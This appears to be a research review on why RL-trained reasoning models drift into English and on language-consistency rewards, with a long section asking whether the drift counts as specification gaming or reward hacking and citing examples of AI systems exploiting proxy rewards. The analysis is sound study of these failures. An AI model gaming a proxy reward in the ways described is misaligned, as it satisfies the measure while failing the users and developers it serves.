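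A correlation can make language mixing look more harmful than it is. Blocking a language avoids this problem because researchers compare the same questions with and without the restriction. But blocking also removes words the model was about to use and makes it write text it would rarely produce. Some of the lost accuracy may come from that disruption, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A blocking test can therefore make mixing look more useful than it is.

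The training record in *Logic-RL* also raises doubts about its conclusion. Chinese words became more frequent in the model's English responses as training went on. If these words had made a wrong answer more likely on a given puzzle, reinforcement learning should have made them rarer. This is only weak evidence, because the responses also became four times longer, which left more room for stray words.

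The direction of the switch may explain much of the disagreement. The model in *Logic-RL* switched away from English, while QwQ switched toward it. If both models reason best in English on most problems, we would expect the first switch to hurt and the second to help. The Gaokao result also fits, because Chinese was probably the stronger language there.

In one result that doesn't fit, Li and colleagues also tested a 1.5B model on English problems at several points in its reinforcement learning. The share of mixed-language responses rose from 25% to 100%, and these responses outscored the unmixed ones at four of the five points where both occurred. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses at each point, so this is weak evidence for a general benefit from leaving English.

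### Training in several languages on purpose

If different languages lead a model to different solutions, a developer could use that variety in training. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents polyGRPO, a method that samples five rollouts per question. One is in whatever language the model chooses, and the other four are in languages picked at random from a list of ten. The method rewards only accuracy and format.

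With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, polyGRPO averaged 70.6% on the English versions of four benchmarks, compared with 66.8% for GRPO with English rollouts only. Over all the languages tested, the averages were 56.6% and 54.2%. But the variety of languages shrank during training. When free to choose, the original model answered the Thai training questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41%. After one pass through the training data, it used Chinese for 82% and English for 17%. After three, it used English for 99.7%.

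The detour through Chinese resembles the delay Chen and colleagues describe, in which a second-best pattern spreads before the best one takes over. It also shows that forcing some rollouts into other languages doesn't preserve those languages if the reward doesn't account for them.

In *ExpLang*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-4B choose its reasoning language by writing a tag at the start. They first fine-tuned it on about 7,300 traces in English and twelve other languages. For the first quarter of reinforcement learning, they gave a bonus for using rarer languages. After that, each correct response earned a bonus for every other response in its batch that used the same language, even incorrect ones. The model began with English only, spread its choices over many languages and then returned mostly to English.

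Its advantage over English-only training was small. It scored 91.5% on MATH-500, compared with 91.0% for a control model with the same amount of training. On a 30-problem AIME test, it scored 31.9% and the control scored 26.4%, but a simpler English-only baseline reached 30.8%.

Gao and colleagues had the original model attempt each MATH-500 problem twelve times, either always in English or once in each of the other languages. The English attempts were right more often (79.4% against 75.7%), but the multilingual ones solved slightly more problems at least once (93.4% against 91.6%). This suggests why variety in language might help during reinforcement learning, when a few extra successes on hard problems could be valuable.

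Both methods are better evidence for using many languages during training than for reasoning in them afterwards. But *ExpLang* also lets the user choose the reasoning language. When the researchers set the language tag to one of the twelve trained languages, the model reasoned in that language on 99.9% of the MATH-500 problems and solved 85.6%, about six points fewer than when the model selected the language. On a set of harder competition problems, accuracy fell from 24.2% to 14.7%. Users who need to follow the reasoning can decide whether being able to read it is worth the lower accuracy.

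### Questions that English may handle badly

Most of these tests are poorly suited to detecting what might be lost by reasoning in English, because the questions were written in English and then translated. They probably never included anything that English can't express easily. The Gaokao problems are an exception, and the model did better on them in Chinese. But exam mathematics tests little cultural knowledge, and the model probably did better because it had seen more problems of that kind in Chinese.

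Some tasks clearly depend on a particular language, such as explaining a pun, judging whether a Japanese letter is polite enough or applying a legal term with no exact English equivalent. A model could still reason about them in English if it kept the important words in the original, as the bake-sale response did with *Kekse* (German for "cookies"), but it would have to notice which words mattered. The moral-reasoning study *MET* comes closer to a cultural test. In that study, forcing an untrained model to use the user's language lowered its score slightly, which is a reason not to assume that the native language always works better on cultural questions.

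The larger risk is that a habit learned in one subject spreads to another. Park and colleagues' Korean model learned to reason in English on mathematics, then did the same on general knowledge. A model could reason about Korean law in English because English worked better for algebra, even if nobody had checked whether it did for law.

### Who gains and who loses

Switching to English helps users who want only a correct number, as long as the model reasons better in English on their kind of question. It matters little to users who never read the trace, provided the answer is still in their language and just as likely to be right. The released models and the Greek study suggest that each condition can hold, but an accuracy-only reward doesn't guarantee either.

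Reasoning in English is a loss for a pupil who needs the working in German, or for anyone whose written answer also switches to a language they can't read. It is also a loss for a developer who wants a model that reasons well in Thai, because the training rewards the model for avoiding Thai. An auditor who reads English may prefer English traces, but a Thai speaker who doesn't read English couldn't check them. The developer therefore has to decide whose needs matter before calling the switch a fault.

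## Is this specification gaming?

Suppose a developer wanted a model to reason in the user's language, but rewarded only accuracy and got a model that reasons in English. The reward was misspecified, because it left out something the developer wanted. It is harder to say whether the model also gamed the reward, because researchers define gaming in several ways and the switch to English fits some definitions much better than others.

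### A side effect or a loophole?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes negative side effects from reward hacking. A negative side effect can occur when the objective covers one task and ignores the rest of the environment. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room might complete the task but knock over a vase of water on the way. Reward hacking occurs when an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess could close its eyes and leave the office dirty.

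The switch to English is more like the broken vase. The model solves the problem, but the user can no longer read its working in their own language. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption if this brings "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot could break.

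*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

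By this definition, whether a switch to English counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park and colleagues trained Llama on Ukrainian problems, hoping it would reason only in Ukrainian, so its switch to English counts as gaming. DeepSeek deliberately left R1-Zero free to reason in any way that worked, so the same switch in that model would not count.

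Krakovna and colleagues place unwanted tricks and welcome discoveries on a single spectrum. The flipped block is at one end and Move 37 is at the other. Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The researchers write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. An English solution to a Ukrainian problem could belong near either end, depending on who needs it.

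### The wrong reward or the wrong lesson?

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct reasoning in the language of the question, but trains it only on Korean questions. The model could earn full marks by learning to reason in Korean, and it could then answer a Thai question in Korean too. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar category, in which the designer has the correct objective but poor training data leads to bad behaviour.

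*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes specification problems from robustness problems. Each of its small test environments has a reward function and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures the behaviour the designers want. A failure is a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same.

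If the joint score is the performance function, accuracy-only training is clearly a specification problem. A correct English response to a Thai question earns the full reward during training but adds nothing to the joint score. This mismatch exists from the first training step and doesn't depend on a change in the kind of question.

Misgeneralisation might still help explain how the habit spreads. The Naive-RL training included no questions in Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese, but the models stopped using those languages too. However, their accuracy in all three rose, so the habit still served the rewarded goal. A model that kept reasoning in English even where this made it less accurate would be better evidence of misgeneralisation.

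### Accuracy as a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. They compare a proxy, which is the reward used in training, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A policy is a way of behaving, so here each trained model is a policy. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

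$$
J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').
$$

In other words, moving from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the omission is safe, because no plan can earn more reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. But if the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Whether an omission is harmful therefore depends on how much the omitted part matters compared with what remains.

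The same test applies to language, with accuracy as the proxy and the joint score as the true reward. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' results, given as percentages and averaged over all ten languages in their benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, as released | 37.3 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, after cold start | 23.5 | 14.6 |
| 1.5B, after Naive-RL | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| 7B, as released | 58.6 | 18.0 |
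| 7B, after cold start | 56.2 | 21.4 |
| 7B, after Naive-RL | 65.4 | 12.3 |

Accuracy is higher after Naive-RL and the joint score is lower, so this pair of measures is hackable. This holds for both model sizes, whether the starting point is the released model or the version after the cold start. After Naive-RL, the joint score is exactly zero in eight of the ten languages, and the average is above zero only because it includes English and Chinese questions.

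If the developer wants only correct answers, the reward is no longer hackable, even though the models and their scores are the same. The true reward is then accuracy, which is also the training reward, so one model can't score higher than another on the training reward and lower on the true reward.

Many developers would probably fall between these positions and give a correct response in the wrong language some credit. Let $v$ be its value, where a correct response entirely in the prompt language is worth 1. The average value of a response is then

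$$
\text{joint score} + v \times (\text{accuracy} - \text{joint score}).
$$

For the 1.5B model, Naive-RL improves on the released version if $v$ is above about 0.21. For the 7B model, $v$ must be above about 0.46, because the training improved accuracy less. Using the cold start as the baseline instead changes these thresholds only slightly, to 0.20 and 0.50. So for a developer who values an English solution a third as much as a Thai one, the training made the 1.5B model better and the 7B model worse.

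These thresholds are probably somewhat too low. The strict language test treats a Thai response with a few English words the same as one entirely in English, although a Thai reader could understand much more of the mostly Thai response. If the released models gave more of these partly readable responses than the trained models did, the formula understates how much the training hurt users.

### How much does "hackable" tell us?

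The label "specification gaming" is of little use on its own, because it applies to almost every proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

Accuracy is hackable even if the developer only slightly prefers Thai, for example by valuing English solutions 99% as much as Thai ones. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one reasons in Thai and the other in English. If the English model improved by a small enough amount, it would have the higher accuracy, but the developer would still prefer the Thai model.

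Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Naive-RL is stronger evidence than needed to meet the definition, because training actually moved the models from the higher joint score to the lower one.

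Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of hacking that better suits such before-and-after comparisons. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which rules out rewards that never made sense as proxies. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In their example, simulated self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a reasonable proxy. Optimising speed breaks that correlation and makes commutes longer.

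Accuracy qualifies as a reasonable proxy. Every response that counts toward the joint score is also correct, so accuracy and the joint score correlate positively in any model that gives some such responses and some wrong ones. If we treat the published averages as shares of a single pool of responses, the correlation is about 0.47 for the released 1.5B model and 0.39 for the 7B one. Both models had lower joint scores after training than before it. So they also hacked the reward by this definition, if the joint score is what the developer wanted.

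*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) complicates this by restating the definition in terms of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. The Naive-RL models are far from optimal, since they still get between a third and a half of the answers wrong. An optimal model would always be right and could reason in Thai or English for the same reward, so maximum accuracy is compatible with keeping every language. The conflict arises because real models have limited skill and can often improve their accuracy more easily by switching to English.

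### When does an omission do harm?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how limits of this kind can lead to the loss of something the reward omits. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot optimises a reward that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

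They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. If each attribute starts at 5, the total value is 20. Raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each reaches the limit and leaves the other two at zero. The rewarded part rises from 10 to about 14, but the total falls from 20 to about 14.

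Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the reward includes. They add that this outcome may not be bad, since the gain could be worth the loss. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough.

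The guarantee of unlimited loss doesn't apply to language, because neither the share of responses in Thai nor the joint score can fall below 0%. But the result about floors closely matches Naive-RL, where both models' language consistency reached exactly 0% in eight languages.

The match holds only if staying in the prompt language lowers accuracy. The benchmark allows a comparison across its ten languages, because the reward ignored language in all of them. On English questions, the 1.5B model's consistency rose from 91% to almost 100%. On Chinese questions, the 7B model's consistency and accuracy both rose. Leaving language out of the reward did no visible harm in these cases, probably because each model was already reasoning in one of its strongest languages. Leaving an attribute out of the reward does harm when that attribute competes with the rewarded one.

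The theory also assumes that the robot eventually finds the best available solution. Real training can fall well short of that. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean on grade-school problems, even though switching to English would probably have made it much more accurate. When a model is less accurate in another language, accuracy-only rewards favor a move toward English, but they don't guarantee that the model will make it.

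If competition causes the loss, holding the omitted attribute constant should prevent it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain on the proxy is then a real gain. Park and colleagues did something close to this by discarding every rollout that was at least half English. With this filter, Llama's accuracy in Ukrainian rose by 10 points instead of 17, but its share of Ukrainian words also rose. However, this approach requires knowing in advance which attributes to protect.

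Another remedy is to revise the objective regularly as people see its effects. In the theory, this works only if people intervene often enough to keep up with changes in the world. Llama's switch from Ukrainian to English took about 150 steps. A developer who read its traces only every 200 steps could have found Ukrainian at one check and English at the next.

### The case against calling it gaming

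Many people would hesitate to call a correct solution a hack. If the owner of the cleaning robot inspected the office, they would see that it was still dirty, but someone who checks the model's English solutions by hand will find that the answers are correct. The program that compares answers graded them correctly, and the model did not bypass it.

The skill is also real, since the 7B OLMo2 model applied its existing English ability to Chinese questions. A teacher might object to a pupil solving a Chinese exercise in English, but wouldn't accuse the pupil of copying the answer.

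*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* defines reward hacking more narrowly than Krakovna and colleagues do. In its definition, a model exploits flaws or biases in the reward function to score highly without matching what people want. The paper's example is a run in which the score from a learned helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

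This seems very different from the switch to English, where the score measures exactly what it is supposed to measure. DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, but its graph does not establish the difference by itself. The graph plots helpfulness scores against programming results, which the helpfulness model was not built to assess. The responses could have become more helpful while the model got worse at programming, which would be a side effect much like the loss of a language. To show that the model had gamed the helpfulness score, the researchers would need people to rate the same responses and find that they had not become more helpful.

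A reward for language can have a loophole. In one experiment, Park and colleagues gave a bonus to responses that were at least half in the target language. They required more than ten words because otherwise a model could collect the bonus with a very short reply in Ukrainian. A model that did so would be closer to the robot with its eyes closed, since it would pass the language check without giving anyone reasoning to read.

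Researchers do not use these terms consistently. The study of models trained to reason in Prolog classed ordinary prose reasoning as reward hacking, even though the answers were correct. For the drift toward English, "negative side effect of a misspecified reward" is a more informative description than "reward hacking". The drift is also specification gaming in the broad sense if the designers wanted the model to reason in the prompt's language. Calling it reward hacking without explanation could lead people to look for a faulty answer checker, but a perfect checker would not fix the problem.

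### Does the model choose English strategically?

Park and colleagues found that measures to keep the model in the prompt language removed much of the gain in accuracy. In their discussion, they take this to imply that the model "strategically" chooses English to maximise its reward.

The lost accuracy shows that English helps the model get answers right, but not that the model knows this or aims to get more reward. In GRPO, the reward normally does not appear in the text the model reads. The training software computes it after the response is complete and uses it to adjust the model's parameters.

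The same paper elsewhere gives the simpler explanation that training reinforces English because English rollouts are correct more often. Antibiotics similarly make resistant bacteria more common, without any bacterium planning to resist them.

Selection also explains some results that would be odd if the model were choosing its language strategically. Qwen stayed with Korean on grade-school problems for 2,000 steps, although it would probably have earned more reward in English. After training on harder problems shifted it to English, it used English on the easy ones too. This looks more like a general tendency that training strengthened than a choice of the highest-reward language for each question.

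A model could still represent something like "English scores better" and act on it. Researchers could test for this by telling a model, before each question, whether a grader would reward accuracy alone or also the language of the reasoning. If the model switched to English only when language didn't count, it would at least be using information about the reward. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same result, so researchers would also need to examine the model's internals. Park and colleagues ran neither test.

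Whether a model gamed its reward does not depend on whether it intended to. A standard example of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues also cite, is an electronic circuit designed by a program that imitates evolution. The circuit was supposed to keep time, but it developed into a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Nobody thinks the circuit intended this. The definitions of specification gaming and hackability refer only to behaviour and results, and a user who can't read the reasoning is equally affected whether or not the model meant to switch languages.

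### A rising score that hides the loss

When English responses are correct more often, a developer who leaves language out of the reward is in practice rewarding English without specifying it.

The developer may not notice, because people often evaluate a model with the same measure they used to train it. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained with Naive-RL had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average joint score at both 1.5B and 7B. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have picked the model that was worst at giving users a correct solution in their own language.

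The drift toward English differs slightly from the usual account of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a designer rewards an office-cleaning robot for the amount of bleach it uses, because cleaning normally uses up bleach, and the robot pours the bleach down the drain. In the language experiments, accuracy remained a good measure of correctness throughout, but it never measured whether a Thai reader could follow the solution, and it became a worse guide to that as training went on.

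Skalse and colleagues recommend testing a trained model before deploying it, because its reward is almost certainly hackable. Such a test would catch the switch to English only if it measured something the reward left out. The joint score measures language, but it leaves out other things. If the model had solved the flower problem in flawless Japanese but still changed the dahlias to daisies, the joint score would have counted the response as a complete success.

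## What happens when the wanted language is written into the reward?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that September. The earlier R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. The paper suggests this may have happened because most of its pre-training data was in those two languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language.

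DeepSeek tested this reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it for about 5,000 steps. The share of target-language words gradually fell without the reward and held steady with it. Accuracy on AIME, the American mathematics competition, was about the same in both runs, but the model with the language reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek accepted this loss because the reward made the traces more readable.

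The drift in this experiment was mild. The scale on DeepSeek's graph runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so the model without the reward drifted by at most about 14 points. Both benchmarks are in English, probably the model's strongest language. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much performance a model would lose if it were kept reasoning in Thai or Ukrainian.

### When does English still pay?

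Researchers have since made the reward depend on the response's language in several ways. To compare them, let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the whole response is in the prompt language and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the share of words in that language. Let $f$ be 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* follows DeepSeek's proportional design and adds half of $w$ to the accuracy reward. Zhang and colleagues tested a much smaller bonus, modelled on the one the French company Mistral used for its reasoning model Magistral. This reward gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. Their own method, M-Thinker, instead gives −1 to any response whose trace or answer is not entirely in the prompt language, even if the response is correct.

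Dobler and colleagues gave a language bonus only when the answer was correct. LANG, the training method that Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer, format and language are all right, and 0 otherwise.

Under some of these rewards, a model can still earn more by switching to English. Suppose it is right with probability $p_E$ when it reasons in English and $p_N$ when it reasons in the prompt language. If the small bonus doesn't depend on accuracy, an English response earns $0.9\,p_E$ on average and one in the prompt language earns $0.9\,p_N + 0.1$. English earns more when

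$$
p_E - p_N > \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.111,
$$

which is a gap of 11.1 percentage points. If the bonus requires a correct answer, a response in the prompt language earns only $p_N$ on average. English then earns more when

$$
\frac{p_E}{p_N} > \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.111,
$$

which means that English has to be more than 11.1% more accurate in relative terms.

The table gives the same calculation for each design. It assumes that every response has the right format and uses only one language.

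| Design | Reward | English earns more if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $c + 0.5w$ | over 50 points more accurate |
| Small bonus for any answer | $0.9c + 0.1\ell$ | over 11.1 points more accurate |
| Small bonus for correct answers | $c(0.9 + 0.1\ell)$ | over 11.1% more accurate, relatively |
| Larger bonus for correct answers | $c(1 + 0.5f + 0.5\ell)$ | over 33.3% more accurate, relatively |
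| Strict penalty | −1 if $\ell = 0$, otherwise $c$ | never |
| All-or-nothing | $c f \ell$ | never |

Zhang and colleagues' description of the small bonus fits both versions in the table. They give an amount for each part of the reward and set both to zero "otherwise". That word could mean that each part has its own condition or that the language bonus also requires a correct answer.

The difference matters most on hard questions. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time in Thai and 10% of the time in English. If every Thai response earns the bonus, Thai has the higher expected reward, at 0.145 against 0.09 for English. Limiting the bonus to correct responses lowers Thai's expected reward to 0.05, below English's 0.09, because so few Thai responses qualify.

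If the language bonus doesn't depend on accuracy, the model can collect it without solving anything. Dobler and colleagues made their bonuses depend on a correct answer after preliminary experiments in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. In those experiments, some models collapsed or learned to earn the format reward to the detriment of everything else.

### What the small bonus achieved

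With the small bonus, the 1.5B model in *Think Natively* still had 0% language consistency in all five training languages on the strict whole-response test. Both versions of the calculation predict this. If the 18-point accuracy difference between training with and without the strict penalty is a fair estimate of this model's English accuracy gap, using English increased the expected reward by more than the bonus would have.

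The 7B model did much better, with an average consistency of 76%. The table breaks this down by language. All figures are percentages.

| Language | Consistency after cold start | Consistency with small bonus | Accuracy with small bonus | Accuracy with accuracy-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 13.7 | 91.2 | 47.0 | 66.1 |
| Korean | 0.6 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| French | 30.6 | 99.5 | 57.9 | 65.7 |
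| Portuguese | 21.5 | 99.1 | 61.5 | 66.8 |
| Thai | 4.1 | 90.2 | 50.0 | 65.8 |

The model stayed in the prompt language except when prompted in Korean, the only language where it was as accurate as with the accuracy-only reward. In the other four, accuracy was 5 to 19 points lower.

The Japanese results don't fit the calculation. Dividing the joint score by the consistency shows that about 51% of the responses entirely in Japanese were correct. The model trained on accuracy alone got 66% of the Japanese questions right, so answering in English should have earned more reward under either version of the bonus. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had already solved in the prompt language at least once, where the accuracy gap may have been smaller than on the benchmark.

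GRPO may also have made the small bonus count for more than 0.1. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are correct and only one is in Japanese. That rollout gets 1.0 and the others get 0.9. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the Japanese rollout has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer gets under an accuracy-only reward. When all the rollouts are correct, language is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO enlarges that difference however small the bonus is. If the bonus also covers wrong answers, the same thing happens when all eight are wrong. The thresholds above compare average rewards, so they don't account for this effect.

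### A language that hardly ever appears

A reward can't reinforce Korean reasoning if the model never produces any. After the cold start, only 0.6% of the 7B model's responses to Korean questions were entirely in Korean. At that rate, about 5% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a Korean response. The equivalent figures are 29% for Thai and 69% for Japanese, so the bonus would have had far more responses to reinforce in those languages.

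Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the run began before or after the cold start, and this explanation depends on it having begun after. Before the cold start, the model answered 2.5% of Korean questions and 2.2% of Thai questions entirely in the prompt language. If the run began then, rarity alone can't explain why the model ended up reasoning in Thai but not in Korean.

The strict penalty did work in Korean. After one round of training with M-Thinker, consistency in Korean was 98.7% for the 7B model and 98.2% for the 1.5B model, although the smaller model had scored 0.00% on the benchmark after its cold start. It must have produced some Korean in training, since the researchers had picked questions it had solved in Korean at least once in eight attempts. This selection wasn't essential, though, because the 1.5B model still averaged 99.7% consistency across the five languages when trained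 without it.

A rare language can therefore spread if the reward clearly favours it whenever it appears. Suppose a group has one incorrect Korean rollout and seven English ones, five of which are correct. The strict penalty gives the Korean rollout 0 and all the others −1, so Korean has a large positive advantage. The small bonus gives the Korean rollout at most 0.1, well below the group average of about 0.57, so the update makes Korean even rarer.

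Training a model to answer in some languages may not make it answer in others. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with their full reward on French questions alone, or on Japanese questions alone, its joint score in Korean was zero. The strict penalty also didn't prevent a decline in Arabic, which was not among the training languages. The 1.5B model answered 33% of Arabic questions entirely in Arabic after the first round of training and only 11% after the second.

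An all-or-nothing reward works less well for rare languages than the strict penalty does. It gives zero to a wrong answer in Thai and to a correct answer in English, so it can't reward the model for switching to Thai until the model's Thai answers are correct. If 2% of rollouts are correct and in Thai, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success and give GRPO no training signal.

Fan and colleagues tried to solve this with hints. To each training prompt, they added the beginning of a solution that DeepSeek-R1 had written in the language of the question. The model then had to continue a solution already in the right language, which made a rewarded response more likely. The hints started as complete reasoning traces and gradually shrank to nothing. Languages with little training text kept their hints for longer, because the software removed hints from that group only once most of its questions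 were producing useful differences in reward.

Gradually removing the hints mattered. In a pilot experiment, a model that received hints throughout training earned more reward than one trained by plain GRPO, but did worse when tested without hints. Its responses also became longer and more repetitive.

Most of the improvement in the joint score came from the language reward, not the hints. On the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged a joint score of 3.3% after GRPO without a language reward, 26.3% with one, and 28.6% with LANG. Hints helped more in Thai, where they raised the joint score from 23.6% to 28.5%.

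Prompts can also make rare languages appear during training. The polyGRPO method from Wu and colleagues uses prompts this way, but it rewards only accuracy and format, so a correct response gets the same reward in any language.

### What does it cost?

The effect depends heavily on the model, the language and how much extra training the researchers add. When Park and colleagues added the proportional reward to Llama's Ukrainian run, the model kept 81.6% of its words in Ukrainian, but its accuracy on grade-school problems was 62.5%, compared with 70.9% under the accuracy-only reward. A fixed bonus of 0.5 for responses at least half in Ukrainian gave similar results, with 85.0% Ukrainian words and 62.1% accuracy. The model's accuracy before training was 53.8%, so both rewards kept about half of the gain from accuracy-only training.

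Besides a language reward, Park and colleagues tried limiting the randomness of sampling. Those runs had about the same share of Ukrainian words as the runs with the proportional reward and were 1 to 3 points more accurate. Each result comes from a single run, so differences this small may not mean much, but the accuracy results don't support the paper's claim that limiting randomness works less well than a language reward.

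Training on several languages together can also preserve the prompt language without a language reward. On grade-school problems, the four-language mixture that kept Llama mostly in Ukrainian gave about the same accuracy as a language reward. On the harder MATH500 problems, the mixture also preserved the language, but accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 35.6% before any training and 47.6% for the model trained only on Ukrainian questions. Park and colleagues consider multilingual training a crude remedy.

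Zhang and colleagues report much better results, but the language penalty may not be the only cause. After two rounds of M-Thinker training, the 7B model was 63.7% accurate and had a joint score of 62.2%, compared with 65.4% and 12.3% after only one round of accuracy-only training. M-Thinker also rewards correct traces for sharing intermediate results with one of the trained model's own correct English solutions to the same question. A large DeepSeek model scores how many they share, and this score can double the reward for a correct answer.

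The table separates these additions. All figures are percentages, averaged over the ten languages of the benchmark.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B joint score | 7B accuracy | 7B joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.0 | 8.1 | 65.4 | 12.3 |
| Small bonus | 48.0 | 9.7 | 58.6 | 45.0 |
| Strict penalty, no judge | 35.8 | 34.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Strict penalty and judge, one round | 39.9 | 36.9 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
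| Strict penalty and judge, two rounds | 44.6 | 40.7 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

After one round each, the full M-Thinker method was 10 points less accurate than accuracy-only training for the 1.5B model and 6.5 points less accurate for the 7B model. A second round of M-Thinker recovered much of this loss, but a second round might have improved the accuracy-only model too.

Zhang and colleagues write that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off", because the trained models give correct answers in the prompt language more often than the released models gave correct answers in any language. This is a real improvement for users, but the comparison is between models with the additional training and models without it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos overstate the result when they describe the same work as restoring language consistency with no loss of accuracy.

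The averages also hide large differences between languages. After two rounds, the 7B model was as accurate in French and Portuguese as the accuracy-only model, but about 6 points worse in Japanese and Thai and 9 points worse in Korean. The model may have kept its accuracy in French and Portuguese because they are closer to English, or because it saw more of them in pre-training.

The judge also makes the reward depend again on the quality of a neural network's judgement, a problem that verifiable rewards were supposed to avoid. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the large DeepSeek judge with a 7B Qwen model, the 1.5B model's average joint score fell from 36.9% to 32.9%, below the 34.4% it had reached with no judge.

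### A larger comparison

Dobler and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the drawbacks of rewarding the wanted language, from nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and training questions in eleven languages. They used puzzles that a program generated in each language, rather than translated mathematics problems. When a model solved more than 70% of its recent attempts at one kind of puzzle, the program made that kind harder. This kept the questions at a suitable level even in languages where the model was weak.

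Each model was trained with a bonus for reasoning in English and, where possible, another copy was trained with an equal bonus for reasoning in the prompt language. Both bonuses required a correct answer. The prompt-language bonus worked well, with 94.9% of those models' rollouts in the language they had trained on.

The small average English advantage mentioned earlier, 1.3 to 4.1 points, comes from this comparison, which found larger gaps in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The smallest Gemma model was also an exception. On easy mathematics, it showed a double-digit English advantage in several languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

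These losses are smaller than in most of the other studies. When Huang and colleagues used a language reward, for example, their German-trained model lost more than nine points on average. Dobler and colleagues point out that Huang's group also used prompts to force the language and tested fewer models and languages. Longer training in the wanted language probably also helps, because the model has time to get better at reasoning in it.

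However, the average leaves out some of the hardest cases, because the 2.5% cutoff excluded languages that a model rarely used at the start. The comparison also includes only pairs of runs where both bonuses controlled the language. The drawbacks of teaching a model to reason in a language it almost never uses could be much greater.

The experiment also shows that a language reward can teach a model to favour its training language over the language of the question. When models trained in a single language were asked questions in other languages, they reasoned in their training language 51% of the time and in the language of the question only 35% of the time. Models trained on all eleven languages consistently matched the question, even in languages that were new to them. Although mixing training languages is a crude remedy on its own, it may therefore be useful alongside a language reward.

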